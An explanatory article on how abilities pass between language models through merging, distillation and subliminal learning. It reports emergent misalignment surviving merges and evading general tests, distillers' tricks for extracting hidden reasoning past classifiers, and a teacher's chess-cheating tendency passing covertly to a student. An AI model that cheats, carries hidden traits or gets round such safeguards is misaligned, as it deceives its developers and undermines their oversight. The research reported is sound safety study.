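Developers can also combine the weights of several models without any training. The simplest method is a weighted average:

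W_new = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂

The number λ sets the first model's share. A more flexible method uses task vectors. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the base model it came from:

τ = W_fine-tuned − W_base

W_merged = W_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a maths model and 0.48 in a coding model, the two task vectors have values of +0.06 and −0.02 at that position. Adding both to the base gives 0.54. Developers can also subtract a task vector, using a negative scaling factor λ, to weaken an unwanted behaviour.

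Models normally have to share a base before they can be merged. Two networks trained from different random weights may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) note in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* that the units of such models need to be matched up before merging.

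Akiba and colleagues' main experiment merged Shisa Gamma, WizardMath and Abel, which all descend from Mistral-7B. Their method discards part of each task vector and drops changes whose sign conflicts with the majority. A search tried 1,000 settings for how much of each vector to keep and how heavily to weight it, and chose the settings that scored best on the 1,069 Japanese problems. The merged model scored 52.0 on the 250 test problems, against 30.0 for its best parent, and solved some that all three parents had failed. Including this merged model in a layer stack raised the score to 55.2.

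Between them, the parent models already had the mathematical and Japanese skills that this ability combines. WizardMath and Abel could do the mathematics but had poor Japanese, and lost marks if they reasoned in English. The developers also designed the search to improve Japanese maths, so the result was planned and predicted. The merged model's success on a Japanese quiz is a better example of an unplanned gain. It scored 77.7, while none of the parents scored above 69.0, and the search had not used quiz questions.

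Careful tuning accounts for much of this success. With standard settings, the same method scored 35.2 and a closely related one scored 4.4. Hitit and colleagues tested more typical merges, combining up to 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four base models and evaluating the results on 16 benchmarks. Of the six methods they tried, only simple addition of task vectors reliably produced a model better than the base and all the merged versions, and the gain was usually less than one percentage point.

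Other evidence on combined abilities is more limited. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a finance model misread a figure when answering a question about a financial table, and a maths model went off topic. The model made by merging them found both figures and calculated the answer, but this is a single, hand-picked case. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which the gains from many merging methods shrank or disappeared when a task required a new combination of abilities.

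### Merging behaviours that nobody trained for

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied what happens to abilities and behaviours that were not training targets when models are merged. One was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in a single field also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice, in equal parts. The merged Qwen model kept 95% of the broad misalignment, compared with 1% when the partner was a harmless adapter.

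Mixing in a harmless adapter also reduced the broad misalignment more than the bad medical advice. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix, the model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A developer who tested such a merged model with general questions could easily conclude that it was safe.

In Zhou and Rodolà's other case, the ability depended on joint training. They used adapters that answer questions about the internal activity of a second model, and tested whether these adapters could extract a secret word that the second model had learned to conceal. Nobody had trained the adapters to do this. An adapter trained on two other tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time. Adapters trained on only one of those tasks reached at most 9.5%, and no merger of the two exceeded 12.6%. Joint training had changed the weights in ways that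 neither single-task adapter contained, and the best weighted sum of the two reproduced only 37% of the joint adapter's changes, measured by squared size.

Zhou and Rodolà's experiments are too limited to support their conclusion that merging cannot create an ability of this kind. They tried a range of standard mergers, and others designed to match the joint adapter, but never searched for the merger that was best at finding secret words. Akiba and colleagues' result depended on such a search. Their merged model's ability to do Japanese maths is also easier to explain, because one parent model supplied the Japanese and the others the maths.

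### When merging fails

Some merged models perform worse than the base model. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged the maths and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B by averaging their task vectors and applying half of the average. The merged model averaged 49.5 on six tests, compared with 68.0 for the base model. It scored 22.0 on school maths problems, while the two models it was made from scored 84.4 and 81.8.

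Lee and colleagues predict such failures from the weights alone. At each position, they calculate the variance of the task vectors across the models, after rescaling the vectors to the same overall length. If I is the average variance, K the number of models and c the multiplier applied to the averaged task vector, the score is:

c × √(I / K)

Out of 22 mergers, 7 failed badly and 15 did no harm. The score exceeded the researchers' threshold for five of the failures and none of the harmless mergers. One of the other two failures combined a coding model with its own instruction-following version, so closely related models don't always merge safely.

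How well models merge depends partly on how much they have changed since they split. Lee and colleagues continued pre-training two copies of a smaller Qwen model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the copies merged without harm. The researchers then trained both for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Each copy improved in its own field, but the merged model scored 20 points below the base model.

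Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, seem to contradict this. They found that conflicts between weights barely correlate with failure, and that the choice of tasks matters much more than the merging method. When they averaged eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on a different language task, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy at identifying what pronouns refer to fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. The best predictor of failure they found was how much the models' internal representations differed.

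However, Cao and colleagues used relative measures, such as the share of weights that changed in opposite directions, while Lee and colleagues' score also depends on how large the changes are. Relative measures of disagreement did not predict failure in Lee and colleagues' data either, but the total size of the changes predicted it about as well as the variance did. Both sets of results fit the idea that merging can work despite a good deal of disagreement, as long as the models have not moved far from their base.

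Results from Lee and colleagues' repair method support this. The method cuts the averaged change to 2.2% of its original size. The repaired maths and coding merger recovered to 67.8, almost exactly the base model's score, but the repair also removed much of the parents' specialised ability. On harder maths problems, the merger scored 30.2, compared with 53.6 for the maths parent.

### Connecting an image encoder to a language model

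Merging requires models of the same design, but developers can also join different kinds of network end to end. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, and a language model turns each token into a vector before processing it. A small network called a connector converts the picture's vectors to the right length and scale for the language model, which can then process them alongside the words. Developers typically first train the connector on captioned pictures, often with the other two networks frozen, and then fine-tune the system on questions and answers about images.

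The image examples have to link visual features to representations that the language model already uses. They don't need to cover everything the finished system will do, because what the model can do with those representations comes largely from its training on text. But the language model can't recover a visual detail that the encoder has discarded.

Akiba and colleagues used this to build a Japanese system that could describe images. They merged a Japanese language model, which had no image encoder, into the language component of an English system that had one. The merged system outperformed earlier Japanese ones at describing content specific to Japanese culture, although the researchers had not trained it on Japanese descriptions of images. However, as with the maths model, they chose the merger by its scores on a task, so they were selecting for the result.

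Models that control robot arms from images and instructions can be hard to merge. *MergeVLA* (2025) merged four versions of one such model, each trained on different tasks, starting with the earliest layers of the language model. The robot still succeeded about 80% of the time with up to 8 of the 32 layers merged, but it always failed with more than 21, apparently because the later layers had become too specialised to average.

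### Family trees on Hugging Face

Experiments like these cover only a small fraction of published models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers can record which model they started from. Some model families go back nearly 40 generations.

The researchers compared models using the site's short descriptive records, which list details such as a model's task, language and licence. They turned each record into a vector with one number per term, giving more weight to terms that are rare across the site. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the records use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms.

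Models in the same family were much more similar than random pairs, and similarity generally fell with the number of steps between them. But siblings, meaning two models fine-tuned from the same parent, were more similar to each other than to the parent. Random changes would have the opposite effect, since two siblings would each differ from the parent in their own way. Fine-tuned models must therefore tend to change in the same directions:

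- **Licences** differed between parent and child in 15% of cases, and usually moved from restrictive commercial terms towards more open ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's licence.
- **Languages** narrowed, most often to English alone.
- **Tasks** changed in 23% of cases, broadly from general ones such as extracting features or generating text towards classification.
- **Documentation** shrank to about half the length of the parent's, and around 30% of derived models had text marked as automatically generated.

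These findings describe the models' records, not their weights, so a child model listed only as English may still retain its parent's ability in French. Some of the similarity between siblings may also arise because developers use the same fine-tuning software, which fills in the same terms. The trees contain only the parents that developers declared, so finding undeclared ones requires other methods.

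Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, looked at abilities more directly by using lineage to predict test scores. Their method gives each model u a vector m_u and each test question i a vector x_i. It predicts the probability of a correct answer by multiplying the vectors together and squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the vectors to fit known results, with a penalty for every pair of models where one derives from the other:

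½‖m_u − m_v‖²

The penalty grows with the distance between the parent and child models' vectors, so results for a well-tested parent also inform predictions about a child with little testing.

The researchers compared the lineage-based method with a neural network that was given each model's size, type and general design but not its parents. Among models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.719 with lineage and 0.460 without. For a much more varied set of models, it was 0.579 with lineage and 0.256 without. For that set, simply averaging the results of a model's close relatives gave a correlation of 0.523, nearly as good as the full method.

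Lineage may not explain all of these gains. The full method also used similarities between questions, which the neural network did not, and the Qwen result is based on only 18 test models. The simple averages are easier to interpret and suggest that inheritance varies by ability. Within the Qwen family, relatives' results had a correlation of 0.612 with a model's score on long reasoning puzzles and 0.433 on graduate-level science questions. The correlation was only 0.175 for following precise instructions, probably because this is one of the abilities fine-tuning changes most.

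## Abilities passed on through a model's outputs

A model can also pass abilities to a model that shares none of its weights. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, DR Tulu's developers fine-tuned it on worked examples that GPT-5 had written. The two models can differ in size and design because the student learns only to imitate the teacher's outputs, which can be either probabilities or text.

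### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted a small network to perform like a large one that would cost too much to run for many users.

A network that chooses between options first computes a score for each, called a logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

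Here z_i is the logit of option i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a teacher has to complete "The capital of Australia is" and there are only three possible words:

| Next word | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 4 | Student's logit | Student, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% | 4 | 57.6% |
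| Sydney | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% | 0 | 21.2% |
| carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% | 0 | 21.2% |

At a temperature of 1, the teacher's view of the wrong answers hardly affects the loss, because their probabilities are so small. At 4 it matters a good deal. The distillation loss combines two terms:

(1 − w) × T² × (−Σ p_i log q_i) + w × (−log q_correct)

The first term compares the student's probabilities q_i with the teacher's p_i, both at temperature T. The second is the ordinary loss on the correct answer at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small weight w on the second term. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the student's parameters by a factor of roughly T², so they multiply that term by T² to keep the two terms balanced.

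In the example, −Σ p_i log q_i is 0.89, and its minimum is 0.83. Training lowers it by raising the student's logits for "Canberra" and "Sydney" and reducing the logit for "carrot". Training on the correct answer alone would have reduced the logits for "Sydney" and "carrot" equally, whereas the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities that "Sydney" is the more reasonable mistake.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised most of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% of them after the researchers corrected its tendency to give 3s too low a probability. They chose the size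 of that correction using the test set itself, which slightly inflates the 98.6% figure. The smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

### Training on the teacher's text

The other form of distillation needs only the teacher's text, which is usually all a company provides when it sells access to a model. Developers collect questions, have the teacher answer them, discard answers that fail a check and fine-tune the student on the rest, using the standard next-token loss.

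Text carries less information per example than probabilities do. In the example above, the teacher would write "carrot" about once in 3,000 attempts, so estimating its probability from text would take thousands of samples, whereas the other method provides it directly. A larger quantity of text compensates for this, and text works even if the two models divide words into different tokens.

Final answers alone are poor training data. If the answer to a competition problem is 204, a student model that can't calculate it in one pass through its layers can learn to output it only by memorising the number. A reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its answer, divides the calculation into steps that are each easier to predict from the ones before. It also contains examples of checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. A student that has learned to write such working can use more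 computation on a new problem, because the network runs once for every token.

许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that Anthropic trained student models on reasoning from its model Claude Opus 4.8. The student trained on the full reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, while the one trained on summaries of the same traces scored 71.8%.

A trace can also leave out too much. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that when problems are so hard that the student can't produce even a partly correct solution, developers must first expand experts' solutions, because experts skip steps that a model would need.

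### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level without learning from a larger model's outputs (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It trained two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. The other learned only by imitating 800,000 samples from the DeepSeek-R1 model.

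| Test (first attempt) | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, easier competition maths | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, and by 25 points on AIME. This was partly because it benefited from the reinforcement learning DeepSeek had already done on its much larger teacher. The experiment shows that copying a strong reasoner takes less compute than training a small model to become one. But someone still has to train the first teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that distillation could replace reinforcement learning altogether. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require larger base models and more reinforcement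 learning.

### Whether students gain new abilities

A higher score on the first attempt could mean the student can solve new problems, or only that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Pass@k with a large k helps distinguish these two cases. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with its base model. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead however many attempts each had, whereas a version trained by reinforcement learning did not. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) also found that pass@k rose substantially after distillation. Reinforcement learning then added about 7 points on average.

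Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to find out what the extra ability consists of. They compared three versions of a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights:

- the base model
- DeepSeek's version, distilled on the 800,000 samples from R1
- a version they distilled themselves, using another teacher's correct answers only to questions that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts

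They reasoned that their own version could pick up the teacher's style of reasoning but little new knowledge. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 60% to 68%, but as the number of attempts grew, the base model caught up with it and sometimes overtook it. DeepSeek's version kept its lead over the base model. Given 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), it solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems at least once, compared with 56.7% for the base model. Another 256 attempts did not improve the base model's score.

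The student distilled on style alone even got worse on some hard problems. The base model had solved 18 of the test questions between one and four times in 256 attempts. The student never solved 7 of these, compared with 2 for DeepSeek's version.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can do only when it supplies new knowledge. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because DeepSeek's version had a different teacher and at least 25 times as many examples, and either could explain its advantage. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so the gap between 70.0% and 56.7% is four problems. The comparison does establish that a student's first attempts can improve without widening the range of problems it can solve, and that a developer who wants to widen that range should include questions the student can't yet solve.

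In another experiment, they trained a model by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned its base model on the correct answers it produced. The base model's test accuracy rose from 62.6% to 74.2%, nearly matching the 74.8% of the model trained by reinforcement learning. The answers were all to training questions, so the base model had learned a way of solving problems that it could apply to new ones.

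Some more recent methods combine the two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning alone can't help with problems that the student never solves, so *TREK* (2026) first gives the student checked solutions from a teacher for hard problems only. This makes correct answers possible, and a return to reinforcement learning then makes them common. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) instead builds the teacher's preferences into the reinforcement learning. All three students tested solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt with this method than with either reinforcement learning alone or standard distillation.

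### Where students fall short of their teachers

In DeepSeek's comparison, the distilled 32-billion-weight model scored 9 points below its teacher on graduate-level science and 3 points below it on MATH-500. Size makes a bigger difference among the smaller models. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9 on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, well above the 9.3 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But it scored well below GPT-4o on the science questions (33.8 to 49.9) and on programming (16.9 to 32.9), so its mathematics scores alone would give a very misleading idea of its abilities.

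A student can also copy a step that it can't follow up. This matters particularly in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers and the teacher supervises them token by token. Suppose a student succeeds 60% of the time when it uses a long method and 20% of the time when it uses a clever one, and it uses each method half the time. Its overall success rate is 40%. The teacher prefers the clever method because the teacher can carry it out. If training makes the student use the clever method 60% of the time, the student resembles the teacher more, but its success rate drops to 36%. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves more generally that whenever the teacher tends to prefer the steps from which the student does worse, a small enough move towards the teacher lowers the student's expected reward.

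### Model collapse

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. Distillation normally uses it once, with a strong teacher. A different problem arises when each model trains on the previous model's output for many generations.

Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare plant, and a model that reproduces this frequency exactly writes 10,000 documents. The chance that none of them mentions the plant is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If none does, a new model trained from random weights on those documents alone would have no information about the plant, and neither would its successors. Such losses accumulate because later generations cannot reverse them.

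Common material also becomes less varied. If each generation fits a bell curve to n samples from the previous curve by the standard method, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each time. With 100 samples, about 61% of the original variance is expected to remain after 50 generations. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors learn as if they were facts.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated an effect they called model collapse. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one. The output got steadily worse, but the damage was minor when they kept a random tenth of the original text in every round.

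Few developers would throw away all their real data and train on unselected output. In a simple statistical model that Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied in 2024, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's data replaced the last. It never exceeded about 1.64 times its starting value if each new batch was added to the real data and all the earlier batches. Small language models behaved similarly.

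Yunzhen Feng and colleagues also found in 2024 that using a checker to filter out bad outputs could prevent the decline, even if the checker made some mistakes. This works best for subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the outputs. For essays or history, the checker is usually another model, which misses some kinds of errors itself.

But filtering doesn't add to the teacher's abilities. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on its own correct answers, its accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 points on test questions. Correct answers that the model almost never writes will also be rare in the filtered data, so filtering can remove errors and still narrow the range of solutions the next model learns.

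### Large-scale extraction from Claude

A teacher's owner does not have to consent to distillation, or even know about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
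| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, and using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

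In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out, which produces reasoning traces to train on even when the original reasoning is hidden. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as the reward in another model's reinforcement learning.

Other companies reported similar activity. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, and Google described attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

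ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises a September report in which Anthropic named seven laboratories. One operation, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges aimed at Claude's reasoning, about nine times the total for the three campaigns in February.

Anthropic's main safety concern is that the students will have the teacher's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, since a student trained on thousands of coding answers sees few examples of Claude refusing anything. (Some traits can also pass to a student through data that has nothing to do with them.)

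### How much the extracted data explains

Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), go further in a joint advisory from September, which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

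Neither account measures how much the student models improved. The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these only show how much the companies wanted the data. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could at most have contributed to later updates.

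Sceptics have a further reason for doubt in DeepSeek's case, because the number of exchanges was relatively small. In its February account, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into small models. That many exchanges would be more useful for grading or teaching particular skills than as the basis of a whole model. This argument is much weaker when applied to a campaign of 151 million exchanges.

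Maxim's *Is AI Distillation Theft or Just How Knowledge Evolves?*, a post on a software company's blog, raises another objection. It argues that large-scale reinforcement learning now has the most influence on the best models, and that no one can distil it through a paid service. DeepSeek's results support the first claim. Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek also applied it to a Qwen model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so that the base could not have trained on such a model's traces. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version.

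The second half of that claim is too strong. Kim and colleagues transferred nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning through text, and Anthropic says that the campaigns also collected grades and tasks for reinforcement learning. But the student models in those experiments were small and had much room to improve. A laboratory whose model is already nearly as capable as Claude would probably gain less from imitation, and would still need its own computing power and engineers to use the data.

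Just Security favours sanctions against the laboratories, but accepts that outsiders can't easily measure what a campaign contributed and that the benefit probably varies with the ability and the model. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the extracted data, which only the accused laboratories could do. Without that evidence, it is reasonable to think the data sped up work on the targeted skills, especially coding and tool use, but the claim that it was the core of these companies' progress remains unproven.

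### Hiding the reasoning

Developers have responded mainly by protecting reasoning traces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google soon stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning traces, probably for fear of distillation. Hiding the traces isn't enough if a user can persuade the model to repeat them. Anthropic therefore stops new accounts from editing the record of a conversation with its recent models, because distillers used such edits to make repeated attempts at extracting the hidden text. A classifier also blocks tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

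Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), from October, cites early evidence that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as specifying that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting large numbers of ordinary answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes a similar mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement, and singles out exact reasoning traces as important to protect for cybersecurity.

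The American agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make those responses less useful as training data. This could also harm legitimate customers whom the provider mistakes for distillers. And a distiller who finds one model well defended can switch to another. Even if Claude's reasoning were completely protected, distillers could still train on the summaries and answers that customers pay for. In Anthropic's experiment, a student model trained on summaries still solved 71.8% of the software problems.

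## Traits passed on through unrelated data

Distillation normally teaches a student model something that its teacher's outputs contain, such as a way of solving equations. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait that its training data never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and another copy of the same model came to prefer owls after training on those lists.

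### The number experiment

The teacher is an ordinary chat model with an added system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation. The prompt states that the model loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. The researchers then ask the teacher to continue thousands of short number sequences. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the request contains 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.

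The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about the animal. The researchers fine-tune it on the number requests and the teacher's replies, using the standard next-token loss. They then ask it 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal and count how often it names the teacher's favourite.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen with 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, one student named the cat 87% of the time. Without this training, Qwen names a given animal about 5% of the time, judging by the average for four animals in *Verbalizing Subliminal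 Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026).

When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from GPT-4.1, it did not acquire the preference for owls. If the numbers had contained a message about owls that any model could read, this student should have picked it up too. Later studies also train a control student on numbers that the same teacher generated without the trait, to check that training on numbers alone doesn't change the answers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when researchers fine-tune the teacher to have the trait instead of prompting it.

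### Learning to read digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire an ability in this way, as well as a preference for owls. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the ability experiment with 100 different seeds.

The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and only its digit outputs count towards the loss. The auxiliary outputs change anyway, because they depend on the same inner layers.

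The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained on 60,000 images of random noise, learning only to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs. It was not trained on any digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher, whereas Hinton and colleagues' student had at least received the teacher's probabilities for "3". It still classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Results ranged from 26% to 76% across seeds.

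### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that when a student model and its teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of training the student to imitate the teacher can't move it away from the teacher, whatever inputs they receive.

Call the shared starting weights θ₀ and the teacher's weights θ₀ + Δ, so that Δ is everything the teacher's training changed. For some input x, let J be the table that lists how much each output would change if each weight increased slightly. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on x differ from the student's by about JΔ. Suppose the loss is half the squared difference between their outputs. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the student's weights by:

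δ = η JᵀJΔ

Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply δ and Δ weight by weight and add up the results:

δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher unless the two models give identical outputs on x. Individual weights may still move away from the teacher's values. Suppose the models have two weights, which the teacher's training changed by +0.3 and −0.1, and J is (1, 2). The outputs then differ by 0.1, and the student's step is η × (0.1, 0.2). The second weight moves away from the teacher's value, but the dot product of this step and the teacher's change, 0.03η − 0.02η, is positive.

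The same square explains why the student gets better at the teacher's task. If the teacher took one small step to reduce its own loss L, with learning rate η_T, then Δ = −η_T∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of L at the starting weights. The student's step therefore changes L by about:

∇L · δ = −(η / η_T) ‖JΔ‖² ≤ 0

The student reduces its loss on handwritten digits without training on any. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent result for the digit network. They add that more auxiliary outputs pass more of what the teacher learned to the student, and that noise works well as an input because it activates every part of the inner layers.

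The two models must start from the same weights. If they started from different random weights, Δ would mostly reflect that difference instead of what the teacher learned, and would be too large for the approximation to hold.

Real training breaks several of the theorem's other assumptions. Both models take many steps, and J changes along the way. Language models usually train with Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately, so the step doesn't follow the gradient exactly. The student normally sees a sample of the teacher's text, not its exact outputs. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because a prompted teacher has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero. The theorem gives only the direction of the effect, which could be too small to notice.

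Kitkana and Arora tested whether the argument holds over many training steps in the digit network. At each step they compared the update that improves imitation with the one that would improve digit recognition. The two pointed in broadly the same direction on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075 (identical directions would give 1). This slight but persistent alignment produced the whole effect. When the researchers removed the shared part from each update, the student imitated the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits dropped to 10%.

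### Abilities passed between language models

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested whether language models can pass on more complex traits. The teacher and student models always started from the same Qwen model, and filters removed anything related to the trait from the training data.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
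| Predicting the outputs of a random neural network (share of variation explained) | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 general answers | 0.27 for the best linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters in a phrase | 11,000 general answers | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | 90,000 number sequences | 0% with male names | 23.5% | 95.5% |
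| Trying to cheat at computer chess | 100,000 number sequences | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The random network is the best evidence that a student can gain something entirely new. Its function was arbitrary, so it can't have been in Qwen's pre-training data, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. However, to learn the function, the student needed the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on text alone learned to answer with four whole numbers, as the task requires, but its predictions were worthless. The French rule did pass through text alone, but this took 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

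The letter-counting experiment is closer to what developers do, since the student trained only on ordinary text answers. The student scored 59.8% with adapters only on the attention layers, which is an unusual choice. With adapters on all the main layers, it scored 44.1%, and a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%. A developer who distils a specialised model into a copy of the model it was built from could therefore transfer part of the speciality without including any examples of it.

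### The steering-vector explanation

The theorem does not explain how numbers can pass on a love of cats. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. Adding such a vector to a model's internal representations can shift its behaviour, for example towards talking about cats.

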